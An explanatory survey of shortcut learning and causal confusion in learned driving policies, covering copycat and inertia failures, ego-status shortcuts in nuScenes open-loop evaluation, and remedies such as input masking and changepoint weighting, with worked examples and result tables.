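# Reducing the sensory input of learned driving systems: reliability, shortcuts and failures outside the training conditions

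## Why hiding part of a driving system's input can help or harm it

A learned driving system is software, built around a neural network, that drives a car or assists its driver. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training on recorded driving instead of writing a rule for every situation. The driving policy is the part that turns sensor readings into steering and speed, or into a path for the next few seconds. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term end-to-end for systems that go from raw sensor input to a motion plan, whereas older designs handle tasks such as detecting objects and predicting their motion separately. Tesla, Waymo and the British company Wayve all train end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's cars have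 cameras and lidar, which measures distance by laser.

Hiding part of a driving policy's input can help if that part carried a misleading signal, and harm if it carried a necessary one. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found policies that performed worse when they received more information, even though a policy could in principle ignore what it does not need. Removing a sensor the car needs makes it drive worse, though perhaps only in rare situations. The usual check, on recordings like those the model trained on, is poor at distinguishing misleading signals from necessary ones.

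### How a driving policy learns

Most driving policies begin with imitation learning, which trains them to reproduce what a human or expert driver did in recorded situations. The recording pairs the sensor readings at each moment with the driver's action. The network computes an action from the readings, and the training program compares it with the recorded one and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Many developers now add a second stage to refine the policy. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these refinements into four families, which include rewards for good driving and corrections from a stronger teacher model. All of them start from a policy that imitation has already made competent.

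*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small policy that drives in the CARLA simulator and was trained on about 3.3 hours of driving. Twenty times a second, it receives the last quarter-second of four inputs: the forward camera image, a lidar map of the area ahead, the car's speed and acceleration, and 25 points along the lane. It outputs throttle, brake and steering. Tesla's system takes in far more, according to the company's account as reported by the technology blog KOCPC. It receives video from seven cameras at 36 frames a second with a 30-second history, plus the car's motion readings, the navigation route and sound. That makes roughly 2 billion tokens (the small pieces into which the model divides its input), which it must reduce to a steering angle and an acceleration.

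Recordings of expert driving don't show why the driver acted. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) calls imitation learning non-causal because training can exploit any feature that occurs together with the expert's actions, whether or not it causes them. High agreement with the expert is also easy to reach when most samples are alike. In Kieto's data, 89% of the samples show straight driving and only 2% show any braking, so a policy that never braked would match the expert on whether to brake 98% of the time.

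Conditions similar to those in the training data are in-distribution, and conditions that differ from them are out-of-distribution (OOD). Snow is OOD for a policy trained on dry roads. If the expert always kept to the lane centre, a position half a metre away from it is also OOD, and the policy's own small errors can take the car there.

This is why the kind of test matters. An open-loop test compares the model's output with a recording, without letting the output move the car. A closed-loop test lets the model drive, in simulation or on a road, so its errors change what it sees next. Open-loop tests take few resources, but they leave out the feedback between the car and its surroundings, as *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. They also miss differences in driving quality. Yang and colleagues note that two paths can be equally far from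 the human driver's path even though one is smooth and the other full of hard braking. Kieto quantifies how errors can build up through feedback. One minute of driving at 20 decisions a second involves 1,200 decisions. One mistake may take the car into a situation the expert never encountered, and so never showed how to recover from. If the policy errs at a rate ε per decision in situations the expert did encounter, its total penalty over T decisions can therefore exceed the expert's by an amount proportional to T²ε, so doubling the length of the drive quadruples the worst-case excess.

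Developers usually hold back part of the recorded data, the validation set, and measure the policy's error on it. Kieto trained on the first 70% of each recording's samples and validated on the rest, where the policy's steering differed from the expert's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kieto does not count this as evidence of driving ability, since the held-back moments come from the same drives. The camera frames also show green dots that the simulator drew along the route for debugging, which no real road has. A policy could learn to steer by the dots, and the validation error would not reveal this because the validation frames come from the same recordings.

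### Shortcuts and brute force

Steering by the dots would be a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but don't carry over to harder conditions. The word is now also used for the signal that such a rule relies on, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions, and which the model uses in place of the real cause.

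In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to guessing when the positions varied, so it had learned position and ignored shape. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, and as the same researchers remark in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, there is then no reason to expect a network to learn the one people intended. Testing on similar pictures cannot show which rule it learned. A bigger dataset doesn't reliably help either, because many of these correlations are real, such as the grass in most photographs of cows.

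A learned driving policy can find many shortcuts in its input. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) describes policies that receive the next point on the route and head straight for it once steering errors have carried them outside the training distribution. This brings the car back to the lane centre when the point is near, but makes it cut the corner when the point is far away.

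A network can also fit its data by brute force, using whatever correlated signals or memorised examples are easiest to fit. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) uses the term "brute-force memorization" more narrowly, to mean learning each example separately. Its experiments suggest that networks trained on real data instead learn simple patterns first, which makes some examples consistently easier than others. Learning simple patterns first is harmless if those patterns are the right ones.

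*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the feature a model learns first is a shortcut. In an artificial two-class problem, each input had a core feature that always matched the correct label and a spurious feature that matched it in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. In one version, each input also had random noise unique to that example. The spurious feature was scaled up fivefold so that the model would learn it sooner. Without the noise, the model learned the spurious feature first, then had to use the core feature to get the remaining 10% right, and ended up with a rule that worked at test. With the noise, it memorised the remaining 10% by their noise instead. Once training error reached zero, nothing pushed the model towards the core feature, so on new examples it followed the spurious one, which was a worse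 predictor but faster to learn.

The same gap appears on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where ordinary training reached 95.6% accuracy on average but 47.2% on the group with the lowest accuracy. Memorised examples are also of little help with new images. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but still differed substantially on new ones.

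*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving. The paper also considers it still unclear whether better driving scores from newer policies built on vision-language models (networks that handle images and text together) come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts through the text.

### Four ways of narrowing the input

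A model that trains and drives without a sensor can't learn shortcuts that depend on it, but it also loses any useful information the sensor provided. De Haan and colleagues give an example where removal helps. A camera sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can match the recorded driving by braking when the light is on. If the dashboard is covered, an identical network has to use the pedestrian in front of the car as its cue to brake.

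Developers can also hide input at random during training but give the model its full input on the road. They do this so that the model sometimes has to decide from the remaining signals during training. For instance, researchers have hidden the inputs that could reveal the driver's previous action, to keep policies from copying it.

Unlike deliberately hiding input, losing a sensor while driving is usually unplanned. A fault, dirt or low sun can make one of the sensors the model was trained with unusable. Unless the developers simulated that loss in training, the model's input is then outside the training distribution.

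A tester can measure how much a trained model relies on an input by removing it, without changing the model's weights, and seeing how much the output changes. Psychologists do something similar with animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, but lost this ability when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. With neural networks, a blacked-out image is itself an unfamiliar input, so part of any drop in performance may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from the missing information.

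### When the hidden cue was misleading

A small calculation shows why these four operations can give such different results. Suppose a policy must either brake or keep going, and each is right half the time. It receives two cues. The real cue, say a pedestrian's outline, points to the right action 90% of the time everywhere. The shortcut cue, say a type of street sign that stands near crossings in the city where the recordings come from, points to the right action 95% of the time in that city and 50% elsewhere. The cues err independently, so multiplying their probabilities gives the share of situations with each combination of right and wrong cues.

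| Real cue | Shortcut cue | Share in the training city | Share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 45% |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | 5% |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | 45% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 5% |

When the two cues agree, following either one gives the same decision. They conflict in 14% of the training situations, and there the shortcut is right about twice as often as the real cue (9.5% of all situations against 4.5%). The rule with the fewest training errors therefore always follows the shortcut, and the real cue never changes a decision. This rule is right in 95% of training situations (85.5% where both cues are right, plus 9.5% where only the shortcut is). In another city it is right in only 50% (45% plus 5%), which is no better than chance. A policy that never received the shortcut cue follows the real one and is right 90% of the time in both places. *Gradient Matching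 for Domain Generalization* (2021) contains a comparable example with four yes-or-no features, in which a trained linear model put most of its weight on the unreliable ones and its accuracy fell from 97% in training to 57% on new data.

Suppose a developer chooses between the two policies using a validation set from the training city. The policy with the shortcut scores 95% and the other 90%, and a larger validation set only makes the wrong choice more certain. Whatever the numbers, the best rule with an extra input can never score below the best rule without it on data from the same source, because a rule can ignore the input. Apart from sampling noise and poor training, validation on data like the training data can therefore only favour keeping a shortcut or show a tie. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that model versions with high validation accuracy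 often did poorly on the test data, and attributes this to the validation set also containing the spurious correlation.

Validation data from other cities can change which policy scores higher. If a share q of the validation set comes from other cities, the policy with the shortcut scores 95 − 45q per cent, which falls to the other policy's 90% when q is one ninth. Validation therefore favours the policy without the shortcut once more than about 11% of the data comes from other cities, provided the correlation breaks there. If the same sign stood near crossings in every recorded city, no statistic of the recordings would reveal the shortcut, which is the central point of *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners*. Dropping the cue can also do harm, because a car that never leaves the training city loses five points and gains nothing in return. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill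 the Classifier* (2023) frames this as a choice between using every informative feature for the best average performance and using only the stable ones for the best worst case.

Randomizing a cue after training can affect a policy's score differently from training without that cue. With the same figures, a policy trained without the shortcut cue scores 90% in the training city, so the cue is not indispensable. But if a tester replaces the shortcut cue with a coin toss in a finished policy that relies on it, the score there falls from 95% to 50%. Replacing only the real cue with a coin toss leaves the score at 95%.

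Randomly hiding the sign during training, unlike removing it, can leave the policy dependent on it. If the policy can tell when the sign is hidden, its best rule is to use the pedestrian then and the sign otherwise, so it still scores 50% in another city where the sign is visible. It does at least learn to use the pedestrian, the real cue, which a network that memorises the exceptions to the shortcut may never do. If the developers instead replace the sign with a random, genuine-looking one in a share h of the training examples, the shortcut's accuracy in training falls to 95 − 45h per cent. Once h exceeds one ninth, the best rule is to use the pedestrian.

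### When the hidden cue was needed

Hiding a useful input can harm a driving system. For example, a camera might indicate the right action 90% of the time in clear air but 50% of the time in glare, while radar, which measures distance and speed by radio waves, might do so 80% of the time in both.

In clear air, the camera and radar conflict in 26% of situations. The camera is right in 18% and the radar in the other 8%, so it is better to trust the camera when they conflict. A rule that always trusts the camera scores 90% in clear air and 50% in glare, the same as it would without radar. A rule that detects glare, perhaps from washed-out pixels, and then switches to radar scores 90% in clear air and 80% in glare. Without radar, no rule can score above 50% in glare, however much data it is trained on, because the camera's signal there carries no information about the right action.

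Training may not find the switching rule. If the recordings contain no glare, the radar never improves a decision, validation accuracy is 90% with or without it, and a developer could reasonably conclude that it is useless. Including some glare is not enough if the policy cannot tell glare from clear air. When a share g of the data has glare, always trusting the camera scores 90 − 40g per cent, which beats always trusting the radar until g reaches a quarter. The radar is therefore worth having only if the system can also detect that the camera has failed. Production cars do this with degradation detection, software that recognises when a sensor is working poorly and warns the driver or changes the driving.

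Average scores hide most of this difference. If glare makes up 5% of driving, the policy that switches to radar scores 30 points higher than the camera-only policy in glare but only 1.5 points higher overall (89.5% against 88%). Other changes between two versions of a model could obscure a difference that small.

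## Driving policies that copied their own previous action

Drivers cruise, brake or wait for seconds at a time, so in a recording of someone driving, the previous action predicts the next one very well. A policy can often infer the previous action from its input, and may learn to repeat it instead of responding to the road. De Haan and colleagues studied this as a case of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them.

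### More information, worse driving

The dashboard brake light example is a thought experiment. The light is on throughout braking except at the first instant, so a policy that brakes whenever the light is on makes few errors on the recordings. Once the policy is driving, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the policy itself brakes. The recordings can't show that the light is irrelevant, because the driver's last action both turned it on and predicts the next action. Switching the light on by hand could show this, because the human driver would not brake in response.

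To test the idea, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard control tasks. These were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, a number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. The comparison policies used the same network and demonstrations, but saw the ordinary screen in the Atari games and random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper.

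All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's score. The policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, they had lower validation error than the other policies but played worse.

The researchers had planted the misleading signal in these tasks, so for driving they cited results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang's team trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V to imitate the game's own navigation system, then tested them at eight places that were not in the training data, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time at each. If the car stopped moving for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention. One policy received the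 car's past positions and the other did not. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the expert's recorded choices, so lower is better.

| | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

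Adding history improved the predictions by about 16% on this measure but nearly doubled the collisions. All three driving measures were worse with history, although the spreads are wide, especially for collisions. The distance and intervention rate don't convert into each other, probably because of how the runs were averaged. The higher intervention rate suggests that the policy with history got stuck more often.

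Researchers had already reported this pattern for an off-road robot in the mid-2000s, and in 2026 policies that received 16 frames still performed worse than policies that received one.

### Why copying fits the recordings so well

If a recording has 10 frames a second and the driver switches between driving and stopping every 10 seconds, the driver's action changes in only one of every 100 frames. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is therefore right in 99 of 100 frames. Its one error comes when the driver has to react, such as when a light turns green or a pedestrian steps out.

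This error barely lowers the copying policy's score on the recording. At the next frame, the previous action is the human driver's, which has already changed, so copying it is right again. An hour of this driving has 36,000 frames and 360 changes, so the policy would score 99% on the recording while missing every change. On the road, the policy copies its own previous action, so a car that starts out stationary never moves, and a moving car drives through the red light.

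A policy that watches the road and misjudges 2 frames in 100, scattered at random, scores 98%. Validation therefore ranks it below the copying policy, although each of its mistakes lasts a tenth of a second and the next frame usually corrects it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) give a general condition for this in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. They call the frames that copying gets wrong changepoints. Training favors copying over the policy that drives best whenever the share of changepoints is smaller than that policy's own error on the recordings. Here the share is 1% and the error is 2%. They acknowledge that the argument isn't rigorous, since a third policy might drive well and also fit the recordings better than copying does. Such a policy would copy most of the time and watch for reasons to change. But copying is simple to learn, and once a network has learned to copy,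 only 1% of the frames still train it to look at the road.

A policy can copy its previous action without receiving it as a separate input, because two consecutive camera frames show whether the car moved between them, and so roughly what it was doing. Wen, Lin and colleagues named this copying the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They proposed two conditions for it: the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time, and the policy can easily recover them from its past observations.

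They tested this on six simulated robots. For each, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the expert's actions and once on those of an imitating policy that took two consecutive observations as input. If imitation had only reproduced the expert's habits, both would be about equally predictable. The imitating policy was more predictable on all six robots. On Hopper, the error in predicting its actions was about an eighth of the error in predicting the expert's. The more predictable an imitating policy was relative to the expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn.

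Wen and colleagues (2021) found the same in the CARLA simulator. A policy given past frames had larger errors at the changepoints than a policy given only the current frame, but smaller errors everywhere else. Because changepoints are rare, the policy with past frames had the lower average validation error. In one test it drove straight into a slow car ahead.

### Cars that stop and never restart

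A policy can learn to copy its previous action even without past frames if it receives the car's speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA on a single camera image, the current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary from one moment to the next, so the policy can learn that zero speed means no throttle. After stopping at a red light, it may stay stopped when the light turns green because its speed is still zero. The researchers called this the inertia problem, and counted a test drive as a case of it if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

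Among policies trained on up to 100 hours of driving, the share of drives that failed through inertia rose with the number of hours. The share also rose when four networks were trained on each amount of data without pretraining on ordinary photographs, so the trend doesn't depend on one unlucky training run.

The effect was largest in a town and weather that the policy had never seen. With no traffic, the policy trained on 10 hours reached its goal in 91% of drives and ran out of time in 4%. The policy trained on 100 hours reached its goal in 55% and ran out of time in 42%. With moderate traffic, timeouts rose from 6% to 28% with the larger training set. In the new town with familiar weather and no traffic, however, they fell from 13% to 8%. A timeout can also mean that the car took a wrong route, so these figures are an upper limit on stalling.

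Ten times as much driving contains roughly ten times as many restarts, but they remain the same small share of the data. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to the variety of the recordings growing too slowly compared with their most common behaviour. Caution alone doesn't explain the stalling, because in the unfamiliar town and weather the policy trained on 100 hours crossed 78% of traffic lights on red, against 64% for the policy trained on 10 hours. In the training town, the 100-hour policy did better, at 27% against 47%.

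As a remedy, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. The network then has to use visual evidence of how fast the car is or should be going, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, and depends less on the speed reading. In the unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% without traffic, from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

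### Training under random masks, then searching for the right one

De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general remedy that doesn't require knowing in advance which input is misleading. They treat the input as a list of separate factors and look for the ones that a policy should use. A mask is a list of yes-or-no entries, one per factor, that determines which factors are visible. The procedure has four steps.

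1. Split the input into factors. In MountainCar these are simply the numbers that describe the car. For the Atari games, the researchers trained another network to compress each screen into 30 numbers (50 for UpNDown) that should each describe a different aspect of the picture.
2. Train one policy under random masks. For every training example the program draws a mask at random, sets the hidden factors to zero, and gives the network both the remaining factors and the mask itself. The network learns what to do under any mask, so it amounts to a whole family of policies.
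3. Try out members of the family. In one version, the policy drives or plays a full episode under a single mask, and the program records the total score. In the other, the program collects situations in which the masked policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and checks which masks agree with the answers.
4. Fit a weight to each factor and repeat. A factor gets a high weight if policies that could see it did well. The program then draws new masks that favour factors with high weights, tests those, and finally keeps the most probable mask.

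The probability of a mask G is proportional to exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ), where Gᵢ is 1 if factor i is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

The third step is necessary because the recordings alone may not identify the right mask. A standard statistical test measures how much a factor helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. In the MountainCar task with the added previous action, the two real causes contributed 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, and the misleading factor contributed 0.027. All three values are close to zero because the car's previous state and action almost completely determine its present state, which leaves little for any factor to add.

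In MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct factors within tens of episodes. GAIL, a method that trains a policy to produce behaviour that looks like the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to match the search on Hopper. With expert queries, the search did better than DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels situations that the policy has reached. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar scores in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, trial play raised the score to that of a policy that had never seen the previous action, but expert queries didn't work in the Atari games.

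The researchers also tested the network from the second step with every factor visible, so that the only change from ordinary imitation was hiding inputs at random during training. This network did better than ordinary imitation in MountainCar and Hopper but clearly worse than the network with the mask found by search. Among the three Atari games, it helped only in UpNDown. Most of the benefit came from choosing which inputs to hide permanently.

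With n factors there are 2ⁿ masks, which is about a billion for 30 factors and about a million billion for 50. The search avoids testing them all by assuming that each factor contributes independently to the score, but the network in the second step still has to work with any mask. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, judged that this exponential growth made the method require too much computation for driving input. Wen and colleagues (2020) compared the masking method with their own on the six robots. The masking method couldn't run on two of them, which have too many input values, and on the other four it scored below ordinary imitation with two observations.

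The remedy also requires the factors to be separate. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the MountainCar numbers so that each one mixed real causes with the previous action, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A camera image doesn't come divided into separate factors. Trial driving is hard to justify on public roads, and they note that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into. They tested the remedy only on these simple tasks, not on driving.

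The remedy also produces a single mask for all situations. This works for a dashboard light, which a policy never needs, but much less well for past frames.

### Why deleting the history is not enough

Removing past frames stops a policy from copying from them, but it also removes useful information. A single image doesn't show how fast the car or anything around it is moving. It also doesn't show a pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van, although a frame from a second earlier might.

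The 2021 paper by Wen and colleagues measured how much deleting inputs harms driving in CARLA's dense traffic. It compared policies given only the current frame with policies also given the previous six, first with the car's speed as an extra input and then without it. The figures are the percentage of 100 test drives that the car completed.

| Policy | With speed reading | Without speed reading |
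|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Current and six past frames | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| The same, with past frames hidden at random in training | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| The same, with extra training weight on changepoints | 43.4 | 36.8 |

Deleting the past frames gained almost ten points when the policy had the speed reading, but lost more than sixteen when it did not. The gain may reflect the test more than driving in general, according to the paper. The training data came largely from light traffic, where the car's own speed may be the main information missing from a single image. Once the policy has the speed, the past frames add little except the shortcut.

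In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison without giving the policies a speed reading. The single-frame policy completed 13.1% of drives and ran out of time in about 11%. It couldn't judge its own speed, so on straight roads it kept accelerating until it crashed. The policy with past frames completed 34.1% but ran out of time in about 36%, typically because it stopped at a light and stayed there.

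The speed reading doesn't solve the problem, because it also led Codevilla and colleagues' cars to stay stopped. Speed and acceleration readings, which researchers call ego status, are necessary for driving but mislead policies that learn by imitation.

Randomly hiding the past frames during training barely improved the success rate. The change was one percentage point or less in the 2021 comparison. In the 2022 comparison, it cut timeouts from 36 to 20 but raised the success rate only from 34.1% to 35.6%, well within the variation between training runs. The policy could still copy its previous action whenever the past frames were visible.

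### Later remedies

Most later work therefore keeps the history and tries to stop the policy from copying. In the 2020 paper by Wen and colleagues, the policy condenses its observations into an internal summary, and a second network is trained to predict the previous action from that summary. Training also adjusts the summary to make this prediction fail. To keep the policy from discarding too much, the second network also receives the correct next action. It therefore already has any information that the previous and next actions share, and removing that information from the summary would not make its prediction worse.

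On Hopper, the full method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The second network alone raised it to 683, but its error on held-out recordings was about ten times larger. Choosing between these two policies by held-out error would therefore have selected the one with the lower average reward. The gains did not carry over well to camera images. In the 2021 CARLA comparison, this method completed 35.7% of drives with the speed reading, compared with 33.0% for ordinary imitation with history.

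Weighting the changepoints more heavily, as in the last row of the table above, worked better. The researchers first train a tiny network to predict the next action from past actions alone, without images. Wherever it makes a large error, the driver must have reacted to something, so those frames get more weight when the driving policy is trained. This preparation takes less than 15 minutes. With the speed reading, the resulting policy only matched the single-frame policy, though it had fewer collisions. Without the speed reading, it was clearly the best of the four. When the weight was too high, the policy neglected ordinary driving and sometimes failed to keep to its lane. Errors in the recorded actions could also look like changepoints and receive extra weight, although the researchers didn't see this happen.

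The 2022 paper by Wen and colleagues gives the network a better shortcut. A small module roughly estimates the right action from the latest frame alone, and the main network receives this estimate together with all the frames. The main network can still use the history, but the easiest way to reduce its training error is now to start from the estimate, which can't contain the previous action. Without a speed reading as input, this policy completed 49.3% of drives in dense traffic and ran out of time in 12 of 100, about as rarely as the single-frame policy. It completed more drives than DAgger (42.7%), even though DAgger could query the expert during training. The method depends on someone knowing which part of the input matters most, and a poor choice could make the policy worse.

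Samsami and colleagues also select factors, but without searching over masks. They compress a bird's-eye view of the scene into 128 variables and keep those whose past values help to predict the car's future speed. Only two remained, and a small network sets the speed from them. They report over 75% fewer stalls and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. They count both because a policy that uses more throttle stalls less but hits more cars. Their selection uses only recordings, and it identifies true causes only if the recordings include everything that influences speed. This is a strong assumption, since a test on recordings could not find the causes even in MountainCar.

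Whether history helps may also depend on the moment. *Not All History Helps* (2026) looks at planners that reuse their own earlier plans. The earlier plans are useful while the car moves steadily, but their trend may no longer hold when the car brakes, stops, restarts or begins to follow another car. Unlike a fixed mask, the paper's system, StableDrive, judges whether the history is still reliable and suppresses it only if it isn't. The moments it targets are much the same as the changepoints.

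In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (November 2025), Huang, Qu and colleagues argue that the inputs are only part of the problem. The recorded path also contains noise, such as a driver's habit of drifting slightly to one side, and a network trained to reproduce this noise will learn to predict it from something in its input. Their method therefore takes its main training target from what the system itself perceives, mostly lane centre lines and the predicted movements of other road users.

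It adds three training signals. First, the policy learns to choose between its own lane and the lanes on either side, with the lane where the expert's path ended as the correct answer. Second, the target path follows the centre line of that lane, keeping the expert's own points only where no centre line is near enough. Third, the policy receives a penalty if its planned path would overlap with the predicted position of another road user.

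The team tested it on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 routes in CARLA. The policy reached a driving score of 78.08 and completed 48.64% of routes without a collision or other infraction. VAD-Base, an earlier system with a similar design, scored 42.35 and completed 15.00%. The open-loop results would not have predicted the policy's lead over DriveTransformer, another recent system, which had a smaller average distance from the expert's path (0.62 against 0.77) but completed only 35.01% of routes without an infraction.

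Tests that remove parts of the method are more informative because they keep the network much the same. In merging and overtaking scenarios, the version that learned only by imitation succeeded in 14.89% of cases and the full method in 54.17%. A version without the imitation objective succeeded in 33.40%, even though it strayed more than three times as far from the expert's path as the imitation-only version (2.89 against 0.87). Its training still used the expert's path to label the right lane.

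These tests measure driving as a whole, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from less causal confusion and how much from teaching the policy about lanes and collisions. The ride also became rougher, with a comfort score of 12.37 against 46.01 for VAD-Base. The method's developers name its reliance on accurate perception as its main limitation, because a misplaced lane or missed car makes the training target wrong too. *CausalDrive* (2026) also treats the recorded path as the source of the problem, but it keeps the path as the target and splits it into the driver's intention and personal style, which the policy learns separately.

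## Planners that scored well without using the cameras

Speed input kept some of Codevilla and colleagues' cars standing at green lights, but it can raise a planner's score in an open-loop test, where the planner doesn't drive the car. A planner that receives the car's speed can reproduce most of a human driver's path with no information about the road. Two groups showed this in 2023 on nuScenes, then the usual dataset for comparing camera-based planners. It contains about 1,000 short scenes recorded by cars with cameras and lidar, mainly in Boston and Singapore. Its makers designed it for perception tasks such as detecting objects, and researchers later used it to test planning too.

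### A planner with 21 numbers as its input

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes AD-MLP, a planner that uses no cameras, lidar or map. Its input is 21 numbers: twelve for the car's position and heading at four past moments, six for its velocity and acceleration (forwards, sideways and in rotation), and three for a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. A network with two hidden layers and about 280,000 parameters uses these to plan the car's path for the next three seconds. The team trained it on a single graphics card.

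The comparison used the two usual measures. Displacement error is the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. The collision rate is the percentage of planned positions at which a box the size of the car would overlap another road user. All three planners in the comparison use cameras, and UniAD and VAD were among the strongest at the time.

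| Planner | Average displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 2.11 m | 0.71% |
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| VAD-Base | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

AD-MLP had the smallest displacement error. VAD-Base had fewer collisions, but only by two or three of 4,819 test samples. AD-MLP's error was 0.97 m, slightly below UniAD's, even when its only inputs were past positions and headings. Adding acceleration cut the error to 0.49 m, velocity to 0.35 m and the command to 0.29 m.

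The command gives planners a rough answer to the problem they have to solve, because the standard procedure sets it to "left" if the recorded car ends up more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. The camera-based planners in the table received it too.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, reduced the input further with Ego-MLP, which used only velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and the command. They removed the past positions because a human driver had produced them and they might reveal the answer. They also ran every planner through the same scoring code and counted a path as a collision if it overlapped a road user at any moment, so their collision rates aren't comparable with Zhai's. A third measure, the curb collision rate, is the percentage of paths that cross the edge of the road.

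| Planner | Ego status in scene encoder | Ego status in planning stage | Displacement error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | no | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base | no | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base | yes | no | 0.72 m | 0.54% | 2.72% |
| VAD-Base | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
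| Straight on at current speed | – | – | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | – | – | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

On the first two measures, the camera-based planners came close to Ego-MLP only when they received ego status in the planning stage as well. On the third, Ego-MLP did worse than both of them, as expected, because it has no information about where the road is.

### Why speed and acceleration were enough

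A car moving at speed v with acceleration a travels about vt + ½at² in t seconds. If a planner is given v and a, its prediction is off only by what the driver changes afterwards. A driver who starts braking 1 m/s² harder than before ends up 0.5 m short of the prediction after one second and 4.5 m short after three, but most drivers change much less than that within three seconds. A planner without a speed reading has to estimate speed from images. At 10 m/s, a 10% error in that estimate puts the planned position 3 m off after three seconds. Much of the difference between the rows of the table may therefore reflect how accurate each planner's speed value was.

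Displacement error also treats the recorded path as the only correct one. If the driver passed a parked van, a plan that waits safely behind it gets a larger error than one that follows the recording closely but scrapes the kerb.

The scenes in nuScenes are mostly easy. Li and colleagues classified 73.9% of the data as straight driving, and 87% of their test samples had the command to go straight. Zhai and colleagues found that nearly 70% of the heading angles in the training set were within 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, of straight ahead. The rule "continue straight at the current speed" therefore had a smaller displacement error than UniAD or VAD without ego status. But it crossed the edge of the road in 8.62% of cases, an error that the two usual measures don't include.

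The collision rate was also flawed. The common scoring code divided the ground into half-metre squares, which were so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' own paths counted as collisions, though none had occurred. The rate could also improve while a planner hit curbs more often. UniAD has an optional last step that bends the path away from other road users, and Li and colleagues found that this step cut its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised its curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

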